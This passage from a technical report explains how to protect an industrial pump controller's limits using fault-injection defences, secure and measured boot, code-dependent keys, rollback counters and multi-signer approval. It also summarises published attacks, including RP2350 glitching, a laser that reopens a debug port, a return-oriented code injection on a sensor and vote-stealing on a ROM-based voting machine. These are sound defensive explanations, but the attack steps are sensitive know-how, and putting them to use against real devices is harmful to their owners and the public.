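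In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 to anyone who could defeat this software. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports no winner after almost six months. The company then switched off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of a winner is mildly encouraging, although $20,000 may not attract many of the people with the skills to win it.

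### What each attack gains

For the pump controller, the damage depends on what the attacker reads or disturbs. An attacker gains nothing by reading the root key digest, because the digest is not secret.

Reading the device secret compromises everything the chip derives from it. An attacker could make a counterfeit controller and decrypt any configuration that the chip had encrypted with a derived key.

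TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* (2026) describes an attack on laptops by researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, who targeted flash chips made by Winbond. These chips contain a counter that can only increase and a secret key that authenticates its value. The laptop uses the counter to detect when someone restores an old copy of its storage, for instance to erase a record of wrong PIN guesses. A voltage glitch exposed the key in about a second, after which the researchers could forge any counter value without changing the counter itself. This cut the worst-case time for guessing a six-digit PIN from 19 years to about 20 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, the only fix is to replace the flash chip. If a pump controller relied on such a counter, an attacker could use the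 same method to restore an older configuration with a higher limit.

A fault can defeat a check without changing any stored bits. When Courdesses ran his unsigned program, the key digest was intact and the signature was genuine but belonged to another program. The same fault could make the pump controller run a program that forwards every command regardless of the limit, and an inspector who later read the write-once memory would find nothing wrong.

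The effect of a fault usually ends when the chip restarts and runs its checks again. An attacker who wanted to keep the pump at 55 would have to repeat the fault after every power cut or leave a small glitching device wired to the board. But an attacker who wanted to steal a secret would need only one successful fault, because they would still have the secret after the chip restarted.

### Repairs in later chips

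At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the chip fixes all four fault attacks. New start-up code addresses the attacks found by Muench, Courdesses and Hextree, and changes to the circuit around the antifuse memory address Cullen's. The antifuses are unchanged, so the ion-beam attack still works and owners have to rely on complementary storage.

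The start-up code is part of the chip's wiring, so no update can change it after the chip leaves the factory. Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version, A2, and withdrew its remaining stock from distributors. It also used about 30,000 chips of an intermediate version, which had only some of the fixes, on its own boards. In *Raspberry Pi Pico 2 Silicon Revision*, a thread on a shop's support forum, a buyer reports receiving two boards with A2 chips more than a year after the A4 release. This is only one report, but anyone buying chips for a controller should check the revision printed on each chip.

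A newer attack may also affect the A4. In September 2026, Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) reported that Ledger Donjon, a cryptocurrency wallet maker's security team, had reopened the debugging port with a laser. The team opened the back of the chip, located the register that controls the port and flipped its bits with infrared light, which passes through silicon. It then read the contest's 128-bit secret. The antifuse that disables debugging still held the right value, but the chip acts on a copy of that value in an ordinary register. None of the fixes Raspberry Pi lists for the A4 concerns that register.

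### Glitch detectors and redundant checks

IOActive measured how much the RP2350's glitch detectors help. The researchers ran a simple counting loop on the chip and glitched its power supply. They considered an attempt successful if it corrupted the count without triggering a detector.

| Detector sensitivity | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Almost 14% |
| Second | About the same |
| Third | Nearly 7% |
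| Highest | About 1 in 625,000 |

At 30 attempts a second, an attack on the highest setting took just under six hours on average to succeed. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers controlled the program, knew exactly when to attack and could restart the chip quickly. The vulnerable instruction also ran every few clock cycles, whereas a real chip may check a signature only once per start. IOActive thinks that a real attack of this kind on well-written software could take several months.

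The glitch detectors are off by default. Raspberry Pi recommends enabling them through the write-once memory, so that they are active before any software runs. A detected glitch only restarts the chip, so the attacker can try again as often as they like.

Redundant checks test a condition twice, so an attacker needs two well-timed faults. This would be worth doing for the pump's limit as well as for signatures. A single skipped instruction in "refuse if the flow is 40 or more" could let the command for 55 through, even though the configuration is genuine and the memory intact. A safer program refuses by default and forwards the command only after two separate comparisons have both allowed it. The RP2350's coprocessor can help, but only where the programmer has added its instructions.

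After seeing Hextree's result, Raspberry Pi acknowledged that two faults are easier to produce than it had assumed. Random delays, which designers add to disrupt an attacker's timing, were also less effective than hoped because Hextree could measure them from outside the chip. Raspberry Pi now advises programmers not to use the coprocessor's delay feature because it can make an attack easier to time.

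Researchers have broken other chips too. Espressif redesigned its ESP32, a cheap processor with built-in wireless, after fault injection defeated earlier versions. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues then bypassed all the new version's security features, including secure boot, with a single electromagnetic pulse and altered flash contents. Detectors and redundant checks seem worth having because they can lengthen an attack from hours to months, but a designer shouldn't count on them to keep out a patient attacker who owns the device.

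### Secure coprocessors

An IOActive researcher with more than ten years of experience evaluating chips considers the RP2350 possibly one of the most secure general-purpose microcontrollers on the market. It costs about a dollar, and Raspberry Pi's terms exclude safety-critical uses, so one might expect better protection from a more specialised chip.

A secure coprocessor is a separate chip that stores secret keys and calculates with them, so the main processor never handles the keys. Small versions are often called secure elements. Manufacturers add defences such as voltage sensors, an internal clock that an attacker can't manipulate from outside, and a shield of metal lines over the circuit.

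Researchers have used lasers to attack the secure chips in three versions of Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys. In *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, Hériveaux attacked the secure memory chip in the second version. The chip had glitch sensors and a metal shield but no protection against lasers. The third version used a newer chip from the same family, which he defeated with two laser faults in *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections*. The fourth version added a secure chip from another maker, which Abdellatif and Hériveaux exploited with a double laser fault in *DeepCover DS28C36*. Both researchers worked for Ledger, which sells a rival wallet, but this does not invalidate the attacks. They show that a secure element may raise the number of faults an attacker needs without making the attack impossible.

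A secure coprocessor also protects only what happens inside it. If it holds the pump controller's secret but the main processor compares 55 with the limit, an attacker can glitch the main processor instead.

### Meshes and erasure on intrusion

Tamper-responding designs try to detect an attack before it reaches the chip. One common method is a sensing mesh, a maze of fine wires that carries a small current. Drilling or cutting through the mesh breaks a wire or joins two together, which triggers a monitoring circuit to erase the secrets.

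A metal shield on the front of a chip does little against a laser aimed through the back, which is how both Courdesses and Ledger's team attacked the RP2350. A mesh wrapped around the whole circuit board covers every side, but it costs more and makes repairs difficult. Some designers have proposed such enclosures for AI accelerators, the chips that run large models.

The monitoring circuit needs power even when the controller is unplugged, so it has a battery. Destroying a secret in antifuses means writing 1s over it at high voltage, which may take too long or fail if the attacker cuts the power. It therefore makes sense to keep the device secret in battery-backed memory and the root key digest in antifuses. If the battery dies, the controller can still check signatures and run the pump, but it can no longer prove its identity.

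Very cold memory can hold its contents for a while after the power goes off, so an attacker could chill it to keep a secret from being erased. Good enclosures therefore monitor temperature too, but this can cause false alarms. A pump controller in a metal cabinet may get very hot in summer or freeze in winter, and losing its secret each time would be a serious nuisance.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

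FIPS 140-3, a US government standard from 2019, gives buyers a way to compare such protections. It applies to cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware and software that store keys and calculate with them. A module can be a single chip or a sealed box. Independent laboratories test it, and its overall level is the lowest that it reaches in any area of the standard. For the physical protection of hardware, the levels are roughly as follows:

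| Level | Main physical requirement | Effect on someone who steals the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parts of ordinary production quality | None |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | They leave traces, which matter only if someone inspects the device |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover or door | They have to find a way in that avoids the covers |
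| 4 | Detection of intrusion from every side with immediate erasure, and protection against fault injection | They have to defeat the detection itself |

Level 3 also requires either protection against abnormal voltage and temperature or tests of how the module behaves under them, while Level 4 requires the protection. The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for an unattended pump house, because the prospect of a broken seal won't deter a thief who has taken the controller away.

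The buyer also has to check which parts of the controller are inside the certified module. A Level 4 certificate may cover only a small key-storage device and not the processor that enforces the limit. The maker would have to run the comparison between 55 and 40 inside the module to protect it to the same standard.

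## Checking code and configuration against the stored key

The root key digest in write-once memory protects the pump only if the controller uses it at every startup. The procedure for this is secure boot, in which the controller runs only code with a valid signature and each program that passes checks the next one. The last item checked should be the file that limits the flow to 40 litres a minute.

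### Secure boot step by step

The first code to run is the boot ROM, a small program that the chip factory builds into the circuit. Nothing checks the ROM, so designers keep it simple. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the ROM can read the rest of the software as data, but the hardware doesn't let the processor run any of it until the ROM has approved it.

The software checks in the sequence below follow CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, which uses them for the security block's own programs. These checks would suit a pump controller equally well. The configuration check follows Wang and colleagues.

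1. The software arrives in a package with a list of digests, one for each of the maker's public keys. The ROM hashes this list and compares the result with the root key digest. If one byte of the list differs, the two don't match and the controller rejects the package.
2. The package also contains the full public key that the maker is currently using. The ROM hashes the key, compares the result with the list and confirms that nobody has revoked the key. A key with one altered byte fails the comparison.
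3. The ROM uses this key to check the signature on the header, a short block that contains the digest of a table of contents. The check fails if one byte of the header or the signature differs.
4. The ROM hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the digest in the header. The table gives each program's digest, its place in memory and the instruction at which it starts. If an attacker alters one byte to make a program start somewhere else, the comparison fails.
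5. The ROM hashes each program and compares the result with the table. One altered byte in any program is enough for the ROM to reject the package.
6. The control program starts. It hashes the configuration file and checks the safety engineer's signature with a public key built into the program. In a text file, changing the limit from 40 to 90 alters a single byte, and the control program refuses to load the file.

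The maker's signature on the header covers all the software, because the header contains a hash of the table and the table contains a hash of each program. CHIPS Alliance chose this arrangement so that the ROM has fewer signatures to check. Olumuyiwa and Foley explain in *Enabling Cybersecurity for High Performance Real-Time Control Systems*, a white paper from the chip maker Texas Instruments, that signature algorithms are much slower than hash functions. Makers therefore sign a short digest instead of a whole program.

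The configuration check is the easiest one to leave out. OpenTitan guarantees the chain of checks only until the owner's first program starts, and the owner decides whether to continue it. A controller whose secure boot works perfectly could therefore still read its limit from an unsigned file.

Wang and colleagues tested this part of the chain on Linux. They altered the checking program, and the operating system refused to run it and logged an invalid signature. The system was set to require a signature on every file it ran or read, so an attacker could not avoid the check by removing the signature.

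The controller also has to run the same copy that it checked. CHIPS Alliance (2025) warns that a physical attacker with reasonable skill can bypass a separate security chip with an interposer, a small circuit inserted into the connection to the flash memory. The interposer could supply the genuine program during the check and a different one for the processor to run. It is safer to copy the program into memory on the same chip as the processor before checking it, and then run it from there.

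#### What happens after a refusal

A pump controller must still run the pump after it rejects its software or configuration. OpenTitan keeps two copies of the program that runs after the ROM, and if the signature check on one copy fails, the ROM tries the other. If Caliptra rejects an update while it is running, it continues with the programs it already has. A pump controller could likewise keep its last valid configuration file until a new one passes the check.

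If no valid file is left, the maker has to choose between stopping the pump and running it at a low fixed rate. An attacker who can damage every copy can force the pump into whichever state the maker chose. Secure boot prevents the attacker from raising the limit, but it can't guarantee that water keeps flowing.

### Measured boot

Secure boot accepts anything that an authorized person has signed. If the engineer has signed a limit of 40 and later a limit of 45, the controller starts normally with either, and the water company can't tell remotely which is in force.

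Measured boot records what the controller loaded. Before each component runs or takes effect, the program before it calculates the component's digest and adds it to a register in the hardware:

new register = H(old register || digest of next component)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. For the pump controller, the register starts at zero and changes three times:

- R<sub>1</sub> = H(0 || digest of the boot program)
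- R<sub>2</sub> = H(R<sub>1</sub> || digest of the control program)
- R<sub>3</sub> = H(R<sub>2</sub> || digest of the configuration)

Software can add to the register but can't write a chosen value into it. Suppose an attacker has replaced the control program. The boot program measured the replacement before starting it, so R<sub>2</sub> is already different when the malicious code takes over. To avoid detection, the code would have to find a value to add that changes the register to the expected R<sub>3</sub>. With SHA-256, this would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

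A Trusted Platform Module has a set of these registers, called platform configuration registers. Caliptra records its own firmware in two registers. One resets whenever the firmware changes, and the other accumulates every change until the next full restart. If someone installed different firmware for an hour and then put the original back, only the second register would show the swap. Caliptra also records important settings in both, including whether the debugging port is open.

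Measured boot doesn't by itself stop altered code from running, so someone has to check the result. The company's server sends the controller a fresh random number, and the security chip signs that number together with the register's value. This signed report is called an attestation, and the fresh number prevents an attacker from replaying an old one.

The server then has to decide whether the value is acceptable. With three approved boot programs, four control programs and ten configurations, there are 120 acceptable values. The check is easier if the controller also sends the list of digests, because the server can then repeat the calculation and look up each component separately. If an attacker edits the list, the calculation no longer produces the signed value.

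Before its own firmware starts, Caliptra can hold at most eight measurements from the rest of the chip. If the chip exceeds that limit, CHIPS Alliance requires attestation to be disabled until the next full restart, because an attestation report that left out a component would be misleading.

### Keys that depend on the code

A chip can also make its keys depend on the code it runs, so that altered code never gets the original key. The standard way to do this is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that also publishes the Trusted Platform Module specification, defines DICE in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how that operating system has adopted it.

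After a reset, the chip calculates the digest of the first code it will run and combines it with the device secret:

derived value = HMAC(device secret, H(first code))

HMAC is a common way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. The specification also permits a plain hash of the two values joined, although HMAC protects the secret better. The chip then blocks access to the device secret, erases traces of it from memory and passes the derived value to the code, which can use it to generate its own keys.

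If an attacker replaces the first code, its digest changes and so does the derived value. The malicious code can't calculate the original value, because the chip has already hidden the device secret. It also can't recover the secret from the value it received, because the function is one-way.

Each program can repeat the process for the next one, using its own derived value in place of the device secret. OpenTitan includes the digest of the owner's configuration in one of these steps. If the pump controller did the same with its limits, a controller with a limit of 400 would get different keys from one with a limit of 40. The preceding program would issue a certificate for the new public key, listing the digests the key depends on. The company's server could then check which configuration was loaded when the controller generated its message-signing key.

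The process takes little time. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra starts and generates its keys and certificates in less than 200 milliseconds.

The Trusted Computing Group notes two weaknesses. First, if a bug in genuine code leaks the derived value, a thief can use it to impersonate the device. Installing corrected first code produces a new value, but the company then has to stop trusting the old one. Second, some makers can update the part of the chip that performs the derivation without changing the derived value, so the company has to trust the maker's update process for that part.

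#### Keeping access to old data

A legitimate update also changes the keys, so if the controller has encrypted its network password with a key derived from the old program, the new program can't decrypt it.

Caliptra solves this with a ladder of keys, one for each security version. The maker raises the version number after fixing a serious flaw. If the highest possible version is 128, the chip derives the key for version *v* by applying a one-way function to a secret value 128 − *v* times. The version 5 key takes 123 steps, and the version 6 key takes 122. Version 6 can apply the function once more to get the version 5 key and read the old data. Version 5 can't reverse the function, so an attacker who reinstalls the flawed program can't read anything that version 6 encrypted with its own key.

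### Limits are cheap to check and weights are not

Hashing a large configuration of 100 kilobytes takes 0.05 milliseconds at an assumed speed of 2 gigabytes a second. Even a much slower chip could check it at every start without a noticeable delay.

Model weights take longer to hash. A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, which take 7 seconds at the same speed. This is tolerable for a controller that restarts a few times a year. A model a hundred times larger would take almost 12 minutes, which is too long for a server that often switches between models.

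Alternatively, the machine can check the weights block by block. The company divides the 14 gigabytes into 3,500 blocks of 4 megabytes and calculates a 32-byte digest for each. The list of digests is 112 kilobytes, and the company signs it once, much as Caliptra's maker signs a header that leads to the digests of several programs. When the machine loads the model, it first checks the signature on the list and then compares each block's digest with its entry. Checking each block takes 2 milliseconds. The list also fixes the order of the blocks, so an attacker can't swap two genuine ones.

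The total amount of hashing is the same, but the machine can check one block while it reads the next from storage. It can also spread the blocks over several processor cores, so four cores would ideally finish in under 2 seconds. If one block is damaged, the machine can fetch only that block again. But many models use nearly all their weights for every word they produce, so they still can't start answering until the last block has been checked.

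Very small blocks make the list of digests unwieldy. Blocks of 4 kilobytes would need 3.5 million digests, or 112 megabytes. The company can then arrange the digests in a hash tree, in which each digest covers the two below it, and sign only the top one. To check a single block, the machine needs only the 22 neighbouring digests along the path from that block to the top.

Checking a random sample would be faster, but it is a poor defence against a deliberate attack. If an attacker has altered 35 of the 3,500 blocks, a sample of 100 includes at least one altered block about 64% of the time. If only one block has been altered, the chance falls below 3%.

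If the model runs on a separate machine, as in Wang and colleagues' design, the controller never receives the weights. It could request a digest of them, but a compromised machine could send the expected answer. The other machine must therefore measure the weights as it loads them, and its security hardware must give the controller an attestation of that measurement.

For the pump, checking the limit matters more than checking the weights, because the controller rejects a command for 55 litres a minute whichever model sent it. But a substituted model could still run the pump badly within the limit, and the audit record would name the wrong model. A matching digest also does not show whether the approved model was a good one.

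### Old configurations with valid signatures

Suppose the pump once fed a much larger pipe, for which the engineer signed a limit of 400 litres a minute. The company later installed the present pipe, and the engineer signed a limit of 40. An insider who kept the old file puts it back. The file is unaltered and its signature is genuine, so it passes every signature check. Measured boot records the old file's digest, but the pipe may burst before anyone reads the report.

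In a rollback attack, an insider restores an old configuration that still has a valid signature. To prevent this, the engineer puts a version number in the signed part of each configuration, and the controller refuses any number below a stored minimum. Wang and colleagues' checker verifies the version number before it accepts new rules. If the controller stores the minimum in an ordinary file, the insider can defeat this protection by restoring an old copy of that file too.

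A counter in write-once bits solves this problem. Suppose the configuration with the limit of 400 is version 6 and the one with the limit of 40 is version 7. After installing version 7, the controller sets a seventh bit to 1, which the insider can't clear. When the insider restores version 6, the controller counts seven 1s and refuses the file.

Such a counter eventually runs out. With 32 bits, it allows 32 updates after the original configuration. An older version of CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification assigns 32 bits to the security version of the first program. If the engineer changed the pump's limit monthly, a counter of this size would last two years and eight months, but with daily changes it would last only about a month.

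The company can make the bits last longer by raising the minimum only when an older configuration would be dangerous. Each file then needs two numbers, an ordinary version for everyday changes and a security version for the counter. When OpenTitan chooses between two copies of a program, it picks the one with the higher security version and uses the ordinary version only to break a tie.

Lowering the limit from 400 to 40 would therefore use a bit, because the old limit could burst the pipe. Raising it from 40 to 45 wouldn't use one, so an attacker could restore the limit of 40, which might leave some customers short of water but wouldn't damage anything.

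If the limit changes often in both directions, write-once bits run out too quickly. The controller could request the current version from the company's server each time it starts, including a random number to prevent replay, but it would then depend on the network. A rewritable counter in a separate chip avoids both problems if the chip protects it better than the Winbond flash chips protected their counters.

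#### Raising the counter safely

The controller should raise the counter only after the new configuration has loaded and worked. If it raised the counter first and the new file was damaged, it would have no acceptable configuration left. OpenTitan has separate commands for starting a new program from the second slot and for raising the minimum version, so an owner can try the new program before ruling out the old one.

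If malicious software set all 32 bits at once, the controller would refuse every existing configuration. The hardware or early start-up code should therefore control the counter and raise it no higher than the version number of a file with a valid signature.

A new configuration may turn out to be worse than the old one. The engineer can't reinstall the old file once the counter has increased, but can sign the old file's limits again under a higher version number.

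Caliptra has a one-bit fuse that turns off version checking. An attacker who could set it would permanently disable rollback protection. Caliptra includes the fuse's state in its measurements, so a server that checks the attestation would detect the change. For a pump in the field, locking the bit at 0 would be safer.

### Who may sign

All these checks enforce the decisions of whoever holds the signing keys. Wang and colleagues use one offline computer to sign rules and another to sign the checking program, and both can stay switched off when nobody is signing. Because the keys are separate, the safety engineer can change a limit but can't replace the program that enforces it.

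The USB signing key receives only the file's digest, so it can't show the signer what the file contains. If malicious software controlled the signing computer, it could display a limit of 40 while sending the key the digest of a file with a limit of 400. The signing computers therefore need secure boot too.

#### Several signers

To enforce M-of-N approval, the controller holds N public keys and accepts a file only if it has valid signatures matching at least M different keys. It must protect the number M as carefully as the keys, because an attacker who changed M from 2 to 1 would need only one signer.

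The right numbers depend on how often signers make mistakes and how easy they are to reach. Suppose each signer approves one in 100 bad configurations and is available 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Bad configurations approved | Enough signers available |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 in 100 | 90% of the time |
| Two of three | About 3 in 10,000 | 97% of the time |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 73% of the time |

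Requiring two of three signers is better than relying on a single signer on both counts. In practice, the error rates will probably be higher than in the table, because a busy second signer may assume that the first has read the file. If all three use the same signing computer, an attacker who compromises it can deceive all of them. Using separate computers and showing signers exactly what has changed since the last version would make the approvals more independent.

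#### Emergency changes

A fire near the plant at three in the morning may require 60 litres a minute when only one signer is awake. If the procedure doesn't cover this case, staff will eventually bypass it, for instance by leaving the USB keys in a drawer.

The controller could let a single signer tighten a limit but require two to loosen it. This helps when a pipe is leaking, but not when a fire requires a higher limit. For fires, the signers can approve an emergency configuration in advance, with a limit of 60, and keep it on site. Anyone who obtains the file could load it, so the controller should accept it only while someone turns a physical key at the pump, and should return to the normal limit after a few hours. To enforce that time limit, the controller needs a clock that an attacker can't stop or set back.

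OpenTitan lets a signer restrict a program's signature to chips with a particular identifier or in a particular state. If the engineer restricted the emergency configuration to pump 3 in the same way, a stolen copy would not work on any other pump.

The last resort is a manual valve that bypasses the controller. The controller doesn't record when someone uses the valve, so the company should fit it with a sensor or a seal.

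#### A signer who approves a bad configuration

If the engineer types 400 instead of 40 and the other signer doesn't notice, the controller accepts the file because the signatures are valid and the version number is the highest yet. If the controller then raises its counter, it will refuse the previous, correct configuration, and the signers will have to approve a new one before the pump is safe again. A corrupt signer could cause the same damage on purpose.

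A second, independent limit would catch many of these errors. The control program could refuse any configuration with a limit above 100 litres a minute, whoever signed it. Changing that number would require a new program, signed with the maker's key instead of the engineer's. The company can also install each configuration on one pump and wait a day before sending it to the rest. This delay would help more against honest mistakes than against a corrupt signer, who could choose a limit that causes trouble only in unusual conditions.

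### After the program has loaded

Secure boot checks a program when it loads, so if the controller then runs for a year without restarting, the check is a year old.

Olumuyiwa and Foley warn that secure boot is not enough on its own, because malware can still enter through a vulnerable communication port. For example, a bug in the pump controller's network code could let an attacker change the limit from 40 to 90 in working memory. The configuration file would still have its valid signature. The measurement register and the derived keys would stay the same, because they depend on what the controller loaded. If the company's server requested an attestation, it would receive a genuine report showing no problems, while the pump ran at 55.

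A full restart removes the altered value and restores the approved program, but the program still has the bug, so the attacker can return the same way. Some restarts do not repeat the checks. CHIPS Alliance specifies that after a warm reset, which restarts the processor without clearing its memory, Caliptra keeps its programs in place and does not verify them again. Caliptra relies on having locked the memory that holds the code.

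The control program could compare the limit in memory with the signed file every second, using almost no computation. This would catch an accidental error or a careless attacker, but an attacker who controls the program can make it skip the comparison.

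## Keeping executable code apart from data

To take over a running controller, an attacker has to make its processor carry out steps the programmers never intended. One way is to send instructions disguised as ordinary data and get the processor to run them. Designers can prevent this with separated executable memory, which means the processor can't run anything it can write as data. This stops an attacker from adding new instructions, but they can often do just as much harm with the existing ones.

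### Code injection

Most computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, and the same bytes can serve as either. Suppose the pump controller's network routine sets aside 4 bytes for an incoming message but copies as many bytes as the sender supplies. These 4 bytes are on the stack, the part of working memory where a program keeps its temporary data. The stack also holds the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the routine finishes. A longer message runs past the 4 bytes and overwrites this address, a bug called a buffer overflow.

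To inject code, the attacker fills the message with instructions and replaces the return address with the message's location. When the routine finishes, the processor jumps to the message and runs it. The instructions could then change the pump's limit in working memory, a change that the signature checks at start-up can't detect.

### Four designs and their update paths

A strict Harvard architecture has separate memories for the program and the data. The processor fetches instructions only from program memory and can write only to data memory, so it could never run the attacker's message. *Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices* (Francillon and Castelluccia, 2008) points out that changing the program then requires physical access to the memory, which is why such chips are rare in practice. A water company with 500 pumps, for example, would have to visit each one to fix a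 bug.

Most Harvard chips therefore use a modified version, with an instruction that copies data into program memory. On the ATmega128, a small microcontroller from Atmel, this instruction works only inside the bootloader, a program that installs updates and is stored in a reserved section of memory. The bootloader copies the new program from a separate flash chip into working memory, 256 bytes at a time, and from there into program memory. The processor still can't run anything in working memory, but it can run data that has been copied into program memory.

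A designer can also put the whole program in read-only memory (ROM) and add a circuit that stops the processor from running anything else. In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues (2009) studied the AVC Advantage, a voting machine of this kind. If its processor tries to fetch an instruction from working memory, the circuit interrupts it and the machine halts with an error message. Attempts to write to the ROM have no effect. To update the program, someone has to open the machine and replace the ROM chips.

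Write-xor-execute uses permissions to achieve a similar separation within one shared memory. Small processors enforce it with a memory protection unit, a circuit that compares every access with a table of memory regions. Under the usual settings, described in *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025), the processor can run code regions but not write to them, and can write to data regions but not run them. A forbidden access triggers a fault. According to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025), some low-end chips allow only three configurable regions, while Arm's Cortex-M family typically allows 8 to 16.

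To install an update under write-xor-execute, privileged software makes the code region writable, copies in the new program and then makes the region executable again. An attacker who gains the same privilege can install code the same way. On Linux and Windows, a program can ask the operating system to change the permissions of its own memory. Many small controllers have no operating system and run their whole program with full privileges, so a bug in the network routine could give an attacker access to the permission table. Some processors let the start-up code lock this table until the next restart. The pump controller should use such a lock if it has one, because updates can then happen only during start-up, before any network message arrives.

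### Lasting code on a Harvard-architecture sensor

Francillon and Castelluccia tested the common belief that code injection was impossible on Harvard-architecture devices. They used the Micaz, a wireless sensor built on the ATmega128. Its processor can't run the packets it receives. Even if it could, a packet carries at most 28 bytes, too few for a useful program.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the sensor's program, for instance from capturing and analysing one sensor, and that the program contained a buffer overflow. The test was somewhat artificial because they added the overflow to a demonstration program themselves, but programmers had recently found and fixed real bugs of this kind in TinyOS, the sensor's operating system.

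The attack starts by reusing code. The overflow replaces the return address with the address of a gadget, a few instructions that already exist in program memory and end with a return. That return takes the next address from the stack, which the attacker has also filled in, so the processor continues with another gadget of the attacker's choice. Every instruction comes from program memory, so separating code and data memory doesn't prevent this.

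The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker sends a packet that starts a short chain of gadgets. The chain writes one byte into an unused part of working memory and restarts the program.
2. The restart resets the program's own variables but leaves the unused memory alone, so the byte is still there afterwards. The attacker sends the next byte in the same way.
3. After many packets, working memory contains the complete malicious program, along with a fake stack listing the gadgets to use next.
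4. A final packet switches the processor to the fake stack. The gadgets on it come from the bootloader, and they copy the malicious program from working memory into program memory.
5. The processor runs the new program, which remains in place when the sensor restarts.

The first four steps take 273 packets for a full page of 256 bytes: one for each byte of the program, 16 for the settings on the fake stack and one to start the copying. The researchers also wrote a worm of about 1 kilobyte that could send itself from one sensor to the next.

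The compiler had merged the bootloader's write function with the instructions that fetch and check new programs, so the attackers could not call it separately. They jumped into the middle of the merged code. Francillon and Castelluccia assumed that any system for sending updates over the network checked who had sent them. This check would not have stopped the attack, because the attack never used that system.

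The attack did not depend much on which program the sensor was running. The researchers' search tool checked ten programs for a way to write a single byte and found one in every program except Null, which is 0.6 kilobytes. The gadgets for the final copying step work with any program on a sensor that has the same bootloader.

The attackers could install lasting code only because the chip had a write path into program memory. On a strict Harvard chip, they could still have run gadgets but not installed their own program. Removing the path isn't practical for most controllers, because the company needs to update them. A better option is to have the hardware disable the write instruction after start-up. Secure boot would also limit the damage, because the controller would reject the altered program at its next restart.

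Francillon and Castelluccia also suggest clearing all of working memory at every restart to stop an attacker from collecting bytes there. This protection is incomplete, because the attacker may find a way to continue without a restart, or the program itself may store received data in memory. Placing code at random addresses helps little on such a small chip, because the attacker can try each possible position.

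### A voting machine that ran only from ROM

The AVC Advantage has no bootloader and no way for software to change its program. Its design dates from the early 1980s, and New Jersey and Louisiana were still using recent versions in 2009. The researchers had no source code and worked on machines that the computer scientist Andrew Appel had bought at a government surplus auction in a lot of five for $82.

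They found a buffer overflow in a routine that reads a certain type of memory cartridge. The overflow let them overwrite only about a dozen bytes, but this was enough to point the processor to a longer list of gadget addresses, which the machine had already read from the cartridge into working memory.

All the gadgets came from 16 kilobytes of the machine's basic software. Almost any sequence of bytes is valid instructions for the machine's Z80 processor, so the software contains more gadgets than its programmers wrote. For example, four bytes in the software load the number 2 into a pair of registers and then return. If the processor starts one byte later, the remaining three bytes store a value in memory, do nothing for one step and return.

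Checkoway and colleagues combined such fragments into operations for adding, comparing, branching and calling functions, which together are enough for any computation. They demonstrated this by sorting a list of numbers on the real machine. The processor reads the attacker's program, a list of addresses, as data. It never fetches an instruction from working memory, so the protective circuit never reacts.

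The researchers then wrote a program that steals votes. The attacker needs access to the machine on the night before an election and has to pick its locks, but doesn't need to remove any tamper-evident seals. The attacker loads the program from a cartridge, and the program has to keep running until morning. The power switch only sets a signal that the software reads, so when the attacker turns the machine off, the program switches off the lights and displays and continues to run on the battery. In the morning, it imitates a normal start.

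The genuine software handles the voting. Once the polls close, the malicious program moves half of one candidate's votes to another and changes the individual vote records to match, so the machine's consistency checks pass. In the researchers' tests, the most visible sign of the attack was the backlight of the operator's display, which they could not turn off. The program took up just over 3.2 kilobytes. The team spent less than 16 person-months on the project, including working out how the machine operated, and estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

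Unlike the attack on the sensor, this one needed no write path into program memory. The contents of the ROM did not change, so an inspector comparing the chips with the originals would have found no difference. An attacker could likewise make a pump controller with its program in ROM forward the command for 55, and the hijacked program could write a false record of it.

The malicious program exists only in working memory, so it disappears when the machine loses power. A separate timer that cuts the controller's power once a day would limit how long such an attack could last. The timer has to work without the controller's software, or the attacker could fake the restart, as they did on the voting machine.

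Researchers first published the general technique of computing with gadgets in 2007, about two decades after the designers finished the machine. Controllers in water plants may also stay in service for decades, so their buyers should expect new attack methods during that time.

### Protecting the program's path

Both attacks began by overwriting a return address. One defence is a shadow stack, a second stack that holds only return addresses and that most of the program can't write to. *DeTRAP* (Richter, Zhou and Criswell, 2024) describes one for RISC-V, an open processor design, built from circuits normally used for debugging. These circuits can halt the processor when several conditions are true at once. DeTRAP sets them to react when an instruction outside a small trusted section of code tries to write to protected memory. The trusted section contains the short routines that save return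 addresses.

The circuits work in parallel with the program, so the check adds no running time, but the jumps to the trusted routines add some. Across four sets of test programs, running time increased by an average of 0.5% to 1.9%, although the worst single program ran 20.1% slower. An earlier method, µRAI, slowed one of the same tests by 8.1%, compared with 1.9% for DeTRAP. The average effect on code size ranged from a small decrease to an increase of 7.9%. Even a 20% slowdown would hardly matter for a pump controller that compares two numbers a few times a second.

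Richter and colleagues had to extend the debugging circuits of their test processor, because current chips often leave out some of the features in the RISC-V specification. The parts that DeTRAP needs would add about 0.14% to the area of the processor core, not counting its memory, so cost is unlikely to stop chipmakers from including them.

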